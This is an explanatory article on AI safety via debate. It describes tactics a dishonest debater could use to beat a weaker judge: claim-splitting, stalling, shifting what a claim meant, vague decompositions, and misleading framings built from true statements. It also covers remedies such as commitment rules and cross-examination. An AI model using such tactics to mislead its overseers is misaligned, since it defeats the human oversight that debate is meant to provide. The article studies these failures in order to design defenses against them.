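# Claim-splitting, stalling and refusal to commit as tactics against recursive debate

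## How recursive debate works and what it needs from both debaters

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, usually a person, who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the system the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which aims to supervise very capable systems reliably with a limited supply of human judgement.

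In recursive debate, one system breaks the disputed claim into parts and the other picks a part to dispute. The debate then moves to that part alone, and the process repeats until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. A dishonest debater can exploit this without arguing well, because it never has to defend the false part if the debate never reaches it. It may be able to keep the debate away from that part by splitting the claim into a great many parts, wording them vaguely, changing afterwards what one of them meant, or using up the rounds.

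### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater can gain only if the other loses. The hope is that a system trained to win debates will open with a true answer, so nobody has to run debates after training. That hope rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

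"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer and looks like the winner until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The two follow one line through a large tree of possible arguments, leaving out other relevant points such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The method assumes that a line chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree. A debater therefore may not leave that line. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

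A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In competitive debating between people, a side is penalized for leaving a point unanswered. Recursive debate needs its different rule to stay on one line of argument, but the rule makes the result depend heavily on which argument the debater chooses to attack. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a won debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

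### Eight steps and one error

The 2018 paper mostly left it to the debaters to narrow the debate to smaller claims. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how an OpenAI team set explicit rules for this in 2019. Each round is about one claim, a depth limit falls by one each round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent formal version of recursive debate. One debater, Alice, replaces a claim *x* with subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q, which together form the decomposition, and states a verdict on each. The debaters agree beforehand on an aggregator, a simple rule that computes the verdict on *x* from the verdicts on its subclaims. The most familiar aggregator counts *x* as true if all the subclaims are true; another is a majority vote. Repeating the move produces a tree that ends in leaf claims,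 which the judge can decide directly. The depth budget, *d*, is the number of rounds available before the judge has to decide. A tree *d* rounds deep has *q*^*d* leaves, and the judge looks at only one of them in each run of the debate.

Suppose Alice claims that the calculation below, which starts from 7, ends at 75. The correct answer is 73, and her only error is in step 6. The judge knows the list of operations but can check only one step of arithmetic.

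| Step | Operation | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | double | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | subtract 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | double | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | add 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | divide by 4 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 7 | multiply by 8 | 70 | 72 |
| 8 | add 3 | 73 | 75 |

Alice begins by giving the halfway value, 30. Her claim now has two parts: steps 1 to 4 lead from 7 to 30, and steps 5 to 8 lead from 30 to 75. Bob disputes the second part. Alice splits it at step 6, saying that steps 5 and 6 lead from 30 to 9 and that steps 7 and 8 lead from 9 to 75. Bob accepts steps 7 and 8, since 9 times 8 plus 3 is 75, and disputes steps 5 and 6. Alice splits these into "30 plus 5 is 35" and "35 divided by 4 is 9". Bob disputes the division. The judge works it out and gets 8.75, so Alice loses.

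Alice would still have lost if she had given other numbers. A claim is true if both its parts are true, so a false claim always has a false part, and Alice can only choose where to put it. Had she given the correct 8.75 after step 6, she would have had to claim that steps 7 and 8 lead from 8.75 to 75, which is false. If Alice instead claims 73 and gives correct values, she cannot lose, because every branch Bob might choose ends in a true leaf. The method also scales well, since a million steps take twenty rounds of halving and a billion take thirty. Irving and colleagues propose the same procedure for checking a long simulation, but caution that it works only if the simulation has no randomness. Otherwise Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable.

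With eight steps, Alice could write out every value and let Bob point at the bad one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses that arrangement for logic circuits. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which give Bob's pointer to a gate and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Recursion becomes useful when the full write-up is too long even for the debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, considers an AI system that solves a problem in steps too large for a person to judge, each of which expands into many smaller ones. If there are *n* large steps and each expands into *n* small ones, the complete version has *n*² steps. In a two-round debate, Alice writes out the *n* large steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, so she writes about 2*n* steps in total.

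### What the zoom takes for granted

The halving looks automatic, but it depends on four conditions:

- Each claim keeps the meaning that it had when the debater made it.
- The parts bear on the claim and together imply it.
- The opponent can tell which part is false.
- Every round moves the debate nearer to something the judge can check.

Alice gave 9 as the value after step 6. When Bob disputes the claim that steps 5 and 6 lead from 30 to 9, she answers that she had rounded 8.75 to 9. On that reading the claim is true, but steps 7 and 8 then start from 8.75 and reach 73, so the part Bob did not dispute is false. If he had disputed that part instead, she would have insisted on an exact 9. She can defend either part when it is challenged, but no single reading makes both true. This tactic is called a commitment shift, and it violates the condition that claims keep their meaning. Bob has already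 chosen which part to dispute by the time he hears about the rounding, and the judge, looking at one narrow claim, may have lost track of how the 9 was used elsewhere. One proposed answer is cross-examination, in which Bob questions a saved copy of Alice that does not know which branch the debate later took.

Alice could also avoid giving numbers. To support 75, she might offer a vague decomposition, saying that steps 1 to 4 are roughly right and that steps 5 to 8 are roughly right. Most people would call 9 a roughly right value for 8.75, so Bob cannot easily show that either part is false. He should attack the inference from the parts to the claim, because two roughly right halves support an answer near 75 but do not imply 75. He cannot do this if the rules only let him pick a part.

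Suppose Alice now gives her two halves with exact numbers and adds fifty more parts, such as "7 is odd", "30 is larger than 12" and "doubling a whole number gives an even number". Under an aggregator that requires every part to be true, these additions don't change the verdict on the claim, and Bob will ignore them if he can see which part is false. If he has to guess at random, his chance of reaching the bad step over three rounds falls from one in eight with two parts per round to one in 140,608 with 52. Subclaim proliferation therefore works against the condition that the opponent can tell which part is false. The fifty parts also have no bearing on 75, so the judge has a reason to throw them out. If a debater multiplies relevant parts instead, the judge has no such reason, and the argument may end up with a flaw that neither side can find.

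A ban on false statements would not rule out any of the fifty claims, because they are all true. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make the related point that debaters in general keep some freedom over which true claims they present, how they frame them and in what order, even when the verdict is correct.

The crudest tactic is to offer the whole claim again as one of its own parts. Alice supports "the calculation ends at 75" with "the calculation ends at 75" and "the calculation starts from 7". No words have changed meaning, the parts do imply the claim, and Bob knows which part is false. He picks it, and the debaters are left with the same claim and one fewer round. This is called stalling, and it breaks the condition that every round makes progress. With a depth budget of three, one stalled round leaves the judge with a two-step claim to check, and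 three leave the judge with all eight steps.

Whether delay helps Alice depends on who wins when the rounds run out. The right rule isn't obvious, because some delay is honest. Irving and colleagues discuss a question about a game that is too deep to resolve in a debate of 100 moves. A debater who says the question is too deep should be able to prove it by holding out for 100 moves against an opponent who is trying to finish sooner.

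Variants of these tactics appeared soon after researchers began running debates. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the problems that led OpenAI to revise its rules by the end of 2020, including evasive answers, sets of true claims that implied something misleading, statements whose meaning shifted, and debates that looped.

### The PSPACE result

The 2018 paper's theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory problems require. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system may give *H* a piece of evidence *x* to check, the question becomes whether *H* accepts some *x*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), and the class grows to NP. Adding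 an opponent who replies with *y* gives ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, ideal debate decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and simulating a process for exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since shown that, for an input of *n* bits, the judge can decide after reading only on the order of log *n* bits of the debate.

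The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Debating a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 100 rounds of halving, but to choose correctly in the first round Bob has to know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only, and said that better theory should examine two simplifications, the unlimited debaters and the error-free judge. The result is much weaker if the debaters are polynomial-time algorithms. Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full for a checker that may use random numbers. Li and colleagues trace the difficulty to Bob's role. The 2018 result requires him to determine directly which subclaim is flawed, and that may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did.

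The theorem assumes a debater who can compute anything, which satisfies the condition about the opponent's knowledge. The other three conditions are met almost automatically in the formal setting, where symbols have fixed values and the rules of the game dictate the halving. They are no longer met automatically once the debaters use ordinary language and choose their own decompositions.

### Commitment rules and well-formedness rules

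Most of the proposed remedies are either commitment rules or well-formedness rules. A commitment rule holds a debater to what it said earlier, and enforcing it means comparing statements from different points in the debate. A well-formedness rule sets conditions that a decomposition must meet before the debate continues, with a loss or penalty for breaking them. The judge can enforce it by looking at the decomposition and the claim it is meant to support. Li and colleagues' protocol has both kinds. Under its commitment rule, Alice loses at once if her verdicts on the parts, run through the aggregator, do not give the answer she gave for the whole claim in the previous round. Under its well-formedness rule, a debater loses at once for proposing a decomposition that the aggregator rejects.

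In the eight-step debate, a commitment rule would hold Alice to an exact 9. It would not stop her from giving fifty trivial parts or restating the claim, since she stands by all of them. Well-formedness rules could prevent both, for instance by allowing at most four parts and requiring each to cover fewer steps than the claim it supports. Requiring every part to state a starting and a final value would rule out "roughly right".

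Irving and colleagues measured the effect of a commitment rule, though in a game with no language and no recursion. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection from a few of their pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 48.2% when shown four. Two players who could see the whole digit, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar did not have to name a false digit and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar had to name a false digit before play began, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.2%. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and credited the liar if any of them worked, so a poor choice of lie does not explain the rise. The liar could no longer adapt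 the lie to the pixels already revealed, and the honest player had to refute only one alternative instead of nine.

Commitment can bind the challenger as well. In another of the 2018 paper's examples, Alice says the first mistake in a very long proof is at Lemma 23.8. This commits her to accepting every earlier statement, so she cannot then reject them one after another.

Both kinds of rule can hurt an honest debater. A debater who rounded 8.75 to 9 for brevity loses under a strict commitment rule, and Li and colleagues' definition lets the aggregator reject a correct decomposition if it is hard to verify. A dishonest debater can follow both kinds of rule by offering a few exact and consistent parts, even when the opponent does not know which of them is false.

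## Dodging the question: OpenAI's physics debates of 2019

OpenAI's first debates between people had hardly any rules. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had two people who understood a physics problem argue about it in front of a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The debaters stood in for AI systems. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and wrong ones, and the team expected the same problem with an AI system that knew more physics than the people rating it.

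The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. A question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. Several other questions looked promising until someone tried to build the dishonest case and found it quite reasonable.

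### The free-text debates

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The team worried that the workers would rush, so it switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour.

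Barnes and colleagues then dropped the baselines and set a stricter target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. Beating a baseline by a few points would have shown that debate helps somewhat, but the team wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage. A high threshold was also quicker to test. They describe the failure of the free-text debates but give no accuracy figure, so it is hard to say how far short of 90% the judges fell.

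In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while judges who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, a little over a quarter of the total, were right only 75% of the time. Short free-text debate therefore helps people, but their accuracy was still well below 90%. The experiment is only loosely comparable with OpenAI's 2019 debates, since its judges were online participants who could not question the debaters. Its debaters were also less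 evasive than OpenAI's. Carro and colleagues instructed them to keep to one coherent line of argument, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position in different words.

### How the dishonest side got away

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question or a request to stay with one part of the argument. The debater could also claim not to understand the question, or complain that it was too poorly specified to answer.

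In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", suggested one possible meaning, and asked a new question about two other cases. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater was pretending to be puzzled to play for time, and added the new question to gain control of the debate.

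The reply can pass for an honest question, because confused people do ask what a question means and density can vary in more than one way. A judge would need to know some physics to tell whether it was sincere, and would also have to remember that the original question was still open. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had dealt with. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of the most compelling part of their case.

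The dishonest debater could also answer every question and still mislead the judge, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and supporting that breakdown with true statements. Suppose Alice argues that the water level falls when the ice cube melts. She says that ice shrinks when it melts, that part of the bubble is below the waterline, and that its air escapes. All three statements are true, but together they wrongly suggest that the water level depends on the cube's volume rather than its weight. Bob cannot show that any of these statements is false, and if he spends his turns criticising Alice's account, the judge never hears a better one. The team noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack than when they had a case of their own. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was also concerned that attack and defence might not be equally easy, which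 is a known problem in competitive policy debate.

### Claims, objections and a verdict on the last round

By the end of 2019 the team had replaced the free exchange with rounds:

1. Both debaters state their positions at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims. The position and its claims together may take up no more than 250 characters.
2. Both then object, again at the same time, to particular claims on the other side or to the way the argument hangs together. Each debater has 250 characters for all objections.
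3. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument. A debater who challenges an objection is willing to let the whole debate depend on it.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the depth budget runs out, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. This verdict settles the whole debate.

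Alice can no longer leave Bob's objection unanswered, because it appears next to her claim and she has to concede or challenge it. Asking a question of her own doesn't remove it. Since both sides write a full case before seeing the other's, the judge sees Bob's account of the ice cube from the start. The judge reads earlier rounds only for context and no longer has to track who is winning over a long argument. Bob can also concede a correction to a careless claim without losing the debate over it.

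The team had not settled who should choose the objection for the next round, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. In principle, this doesn't disadvantage an honest Bob. If he concedes every sound objection to his own case and makes only sound objections to Alice's, he is right about everything that either of them disputes. But Alice, the dishonest debater, can use the choice to avoid her weakest point. She can concede the objection that hurts her most and move the debate to an objection against Bob's case. If she wins on that objection, her concession doesn't affect the result.

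Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that exactly one debater was making only true claims and trying to be as helpful as possible. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and could decide the debate on clear evidence of a lie without weighing one whole case against the other. This assumption may fail early in training, when both AI debaters might lie. The team argued that honesty would still be the best strategy as long as it beat every dishonest one. They were less sure that a debater would ever learn it, because the judge might not reliably reward a debater for lying less.

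The researchers were also unsure what a judge should conclude from a concession. When a debate ended early because no objection was still in dispute, they told the judge to assume that he or she would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection after a debate about it, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection. They were "pretty sure this is not a correct description" of how a judge should reason, because debaters also object and concede for tactical reasons.

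Suppose Bob is honest and has a 90% chance of winning a debate against Alice. Alice gains from any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success, even if it is probably wrong. She raises one that Bob would defeat four times out of five. If he challenges it, his chance of winning the debate drops to 80%. If conceding it would leave him at 85%, he concedes, and the judge wrongly infers that the objection was probably sound. Telling judges to read less into concessions would not solve the problem, because conceding would then hurt debaters' chances less and they would do it more often. The right inference depends on how debaters behave, which depends on what judges infer. A missing objection is also hard to interpret, because the claim may be sound or the opponent may only have expected to gain more by attacking something else.

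### Whether the parts support the whole

The misleading framework required a further rule, because if Bob has to pick one of Alice's claims for the next round and all of them are true, he loses whichever he picks. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added one more item to every argument, the question "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" They called this a meta-debate. Bob can now accept that ice shrinks, that part of the bubble is under water and that its air escapes, and choose to debate whether these facts favour Alice's answer. He can do the same in the eight-step calculation, where Alice offered two "roughly right" halves in support of an exact 75. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument, but the new version made the structure a part of every argument that either side could dispute.

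This gives Bob something false to attack whenever Alice's answer is wrong and her parts are true, but that claim may be no smaller than the original one. To decide whether the three facts about the ice cube make the level fall, a judge needs the same insight about weight that the original question required. A misleading framework can leave nearly all the difficulty in the step from Alice's parts to her answer, and Bob has used up a round reaching that step.

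Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because truth had proved hard to define. They give the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Instead, each claim became a subquestion with an answer, the opponent could propose a different answer, and the judge picked the better one. This change also works against vagueness. If the subquestion is what value the calculation has after step 6, and Alice answers "about 9" while Bob answers 8.75, the judge can pick the better answer without ruling on whether Alice's is true. A definite correct answer will usually beat one that avoids commitment, provided that the honest side knows the correct answer.

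Picking the better answer goes wrong when answers are probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. Alice's answer looks better whenever the claim is true, so she wins 98% of the time, and training debaters to win would teach them to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed training debaters for the highest expected score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. A logarithmic rule, for example, penalizes Alice so heavily when the claim is false that her average penalty is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for Bob.

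A "question-definer", who never saw the debate, answered queries about what the original problem meant, so that debates would not turn into arguments about its wording. This removed one excuse for not answering, but it would not have helped with the question about density, because a debater had made up that question during the debate. The team also screened judges, who had to get all five questions on a critical reasoning test right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

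Barnes and Christiano list the structured format as their solution to evasiveness, but they publish no comparison of debates with and without it. The evidence that it worked comes from the judgement of the people who ran and played the debates. The team also found that ambiguous wording became a particular problem after introducing recursion.

### Rules from competitive debating

Competitive debaters have had decades to deal with opponents who dodge. In the May 2026 post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former high-school debater proposed borrowing from American policy debate. In policy debate, two teams of two argue for and against a resolution. Each speaker gives a long "constructive" speech, takes three minutes of questions from the other team, and later gives a shorter rebuttal. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals. The team defending the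 resolution speaks first and last.

The post was a response to experiments in which AI critics learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could reply. A ban on new arguments late in the debate addresses this directly, and a judge can enforce it by comparing the speeches, but each side must then set out its whole case at the start. Ethan Elasky, a former debater who now works on AI debate, pointed out in reply that this would limit debate to conclusions with a proof short enough to write out, which is the limit recursion was meant to overcome. He suggested a looser rule for free-text debates, under which an argument must appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. That would suit short exchanges like those of 2019, though a debater could still evade it by presenting an old argument as a response.

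Competitive debating penalizes debaters who leave arguments unanswered. The same penalty would punish the crudest evasion in the 2019 debates, but it would also reward debaters for making more arguments than their opponents have room to answer. Many policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as they can. The post asks whether AI debaters under a similar limit would start writing in a compressed language that is hard for people to follow. OpenAI's rules gave debaters less reason to do this, because they capped the length of each argument and let only one objection go on to the next round.

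The questioning after each constructive speech would help less than it might seem, because the speaker knows how the debate is going and can shape the answers to fit, as the dishonest debater did in the exchange about density. Policy debate's rules for evidence may carry over better. According to *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), debaters build their cases from "cards", each containing a quotation from a published source, a citation and a short statement of what the quotation is meant to show. A judge can decide whether a quotation supports one sentence, because the question is narrow.

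Former debaters who replied to the post thought competitive debating was more useful for learning how debate fails than for learning how to fix it. David Africa wrote that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and talk very fast because judges reward it. Africa also warned that extra roles would make it harder to analyse self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Elasky added that teams in the most competitive formats often don't debate the announced resolution at all. If so, years of strict rules have not stopped debaters from avoiding the question entirely.

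No one in the discussion reported testing these rules against evasive AI debaters. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) came fairly close in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, though they were studying confidence. They ran 60 three-round debates on policy topics between ten language models. In rebuttals, a model had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it, and the AI judges tracked unanswered arguments. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chances of winning. The average rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances above 75%. Debaters this confident would probably challenge many objections they ought to concede, which would weaken the third step of OpenAI's procedure. However, the models date from early 2025, and they rated their chances in the whole debate, not on single points.

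### Whether a judge can see a dodge

A rule against evasion needs a judge who can recognise a non-answer. Some evidence on whether language models can do this comes from political interviews. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to classify the answers that four US presidents gave to interviewers. One task was to label each answer as a clear reply, an ambivalent reply or a clear non-reply, and the other was to assign it to one of nine finer types. The organisers scored both tasks by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both misses and false alarms, and weights every category equally. The best score was 0.89 on the three broad labels but only 0.68 on the nine types, where the median was about 0.52.

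The nine types, which one competing team sets out in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), correspond roughly to the tactics of 2019:

| Tactic in the physics debates | Nearest type in the competition | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the question | Dodging | Ambivalent |
| Asking a new question instead | Deflection | Ambivalent |
| Claiming not to understand | Clarification | Clear non-reply |
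| Calling the question ill-specified | Declining to answer, or clarification | Clear non-reply |
| True statements in a misleading framework | Explicit | Clear reply |

Open refusals are easy to spot. The human annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply; their agreement on that distinction was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports lower overall agreement, at 0.64 for the broad labels and 0.48 for the nine types. Ambivalent answers cause most of the difficulty and are also the most common. They make up 59% of the training data described in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), against 10% for clear non-replies, and when the Duluth system made errors, it mostly confused ambivalent answers with clear replies.

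A misleading framework would pass such a test, because Alice does answer the question. Even a correct label doesn't reveal a debater's motives. A system could easily recognise the reply about density as a request for clarification, but an honest debater who was confused might have written the same words. Thomas and colleagues themselves warn against treating the labels as evidence of whether a speaker is truthful.

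Company managers answering financial analysts show a similar pattern. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) sorted managers' answers into direct, intermediate and fully evasive, and tested several models on 1,000 expert-labelled examples. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.5 out of 100 on fully evasive answers but 79.3 on intermediate ones, which talk around the point. *Lie to me* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier text-based detectors, which catch outright refusals but miss replies that seem to answer while avoiding the substance. Newer models may do better. But neither the presidents nor the managers had practised against the detector. A debater trained to win before an AI judge would have, and would have good reason to replace open refusals with ambivalent answers.

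Stricter judging would also hurt honest debaters. Ma and colleagues trained a small model that did slightly better overall than the large ones, and just over half of its mistakes were direct answers that it marked as intermediate. Hedged wording was often the cause. One manager, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied, "We do expect it to occur soon", and the model classified this as partly evasive. A debater judged this way would learn to leave out honest doubts.

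## Changing what a claim meant: the prime-counting and iceberg debates

OpenAI's structured rounds made objections harder to ignore, but each round also took one claim out of context, and 250 characters rarely left room to say exactly what the claim meant. The dishonest debater could therefore decide what it meant after the opponent attacked it. Barnes and colleagues call this the ambiguity problem, and their simplest example is a debate about counting primes.

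### Counting one prime twice

Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. After one round, the dispute has narrowed to her claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She splits this into two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. Both lists are correct, but she has counted 5 twice.

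The word "between" can include both ends of an interval, one end or neither:

| "Between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both parts are true, but they overlap, so they do not add up to five primes |
| The upper end only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second part is false |
| The lower end only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first part is false |
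| Neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | Both parts are false, and 5 is missing |

Alice loses on every row, but she never has to pick one. She can use the second row to defend the first part and the third row to defend the second. The judge sees only the part Bob attacked, and Alice is right about that part.

Bob could handle this example by asking what "between" means before he attacks anything, or by objecting that the two intervals overlap. Both remedies work only if a sentence or two can clear up the ambiguity.

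### The iceberg and its air bubble

One of the physics debates was about an iceberg that floats in a tub and has a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with its air, or only the ice that remains after the air escapes.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the air weighs practically nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres of water. Of these, 700 litres are ice and 200 are the part of the bubble below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles until 900 litres of it are submerged. The ice alone now displaces 200 litres more than before, as the debater said. But the total displacement of ice and air is still 900 litres, so the water level does not change.

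The argument has two steps:

1. X is true. (The iceberg's displacement increases.)
2. X implies Y. (If it increases, the water spills over.)

Neither reading of X makes both steps work, because on one X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other X implies Y but is false. If Bob attacks step 1, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he attacks step 2, she says she meant everything taking up room in the water. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

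Bob can try to explain to the judge that Alice first used the phrase for the total amount of water pushed aside and is now defending only a statement about the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this worked only sometimes. The explanation takes up much of a short turn, and the judge has to keep two meanings of an unfamiliar term in mind.

Bob can also ask for a definition before choosing what to attack, but the definition may be ambiguous too. The displacement "due to" the iceberg might be the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that weighs as much as the iceberg. Weight might mean the force pressing down on the water or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the air helps hold the iceberg up. The displacement might even include displaced air. If the judge can't read enough text to rule out all but one meaning, Alice always has at least two left to choose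 from. The judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because Bob has the same character limit and will be ambiguous too.

### Questioning a copy that does not know what comes next

The OpenAI team added cross-examination to its rules as a remedy. Alice can change her meaning only because she knows which step Bob has attacked, so Bob questions a version of her that doesn't know.

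Bob can pick anything Alice wrote earlier, whether a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous question, and question a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing it. Each question and reply is limited to 200 characters. Bob may ask roughly ten times, then choose one reply to show the judge in place of an argument of his own. The transcript shows whom he questioned, but the questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes.

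In the prime debate, Bob asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for "greater than", "less than" and "equal to". The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. This is the second row of the table, so Bob attacks the second part, and Alice has to find two primes in an interval that contains only 7. If the copy had included both ends, the intervals would have overlapped, and Bob would have attacked the step from the parts to the total.

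In the iceberg debate, he asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers ice and air or ice alone. If the copy says ice alone, he attacks the inference, since more submerged ice does not mean more displaced water in total. If it says ice and air, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.

Alice is unlikely to escape by having her copies give different answers, because they answer without seeing Bob's attack. Suppose each copy picks one of the two readings at random. Bob can attack either step, and if Alice retreats to the reading that saves it, he needs only one copy that gave the other reading to quote against her. With ten copies, the chance that none did is 1 in 1,024. If the copies all give consistent answers instead, those answers show Bob where the false step is.

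The effect is much as if Alice had defined every term in her argument at the start, but the debaters write out only the few definitions Bob asks for. Cross-examination can also establish claims that both sides accept. The team intended to settle the meaning of the debaters' own questions in a similar way. A question would mean whatever a snapshot of the questioner, taken when the question was written, would say it meant. That would have dealt with the dishonest debater in 2019 who replied to a question about the ice by asking what "the density varying" meant.

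Letting debaters choose among ten replies can hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies give a careless or badly worded answer one time in twenty, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer, and can show the judge only that answer. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no figures for how often judges reached the right verdict with and without it. The examples also involve honest debaters who already understood the ambiguity and knew what to ask.

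### Refusing to answer

A copy can also decline to choose, for example by replying that neither reading of the iceberg claim is correct. The team hoped that Bob could rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy kept refusing, quote its refusals to the judge as evidence of evasion. The judge would then have to decide whether the refusals were sincere, as with the evasive replies of 2019.

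Barnes and colleagues have a better reply, which does not depend on motives. Suppose Bob asks whether Alice agrees with some claim C, and her copy says that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. She concedes nothing by this, but if she later rests her case on C, Bob can show the judge that she declined to affirm it. Alice needs specific claims to get from her evidence to her answer, and she can no longer use any that she has refused to affirm. If she refuses them all, she has no argument.

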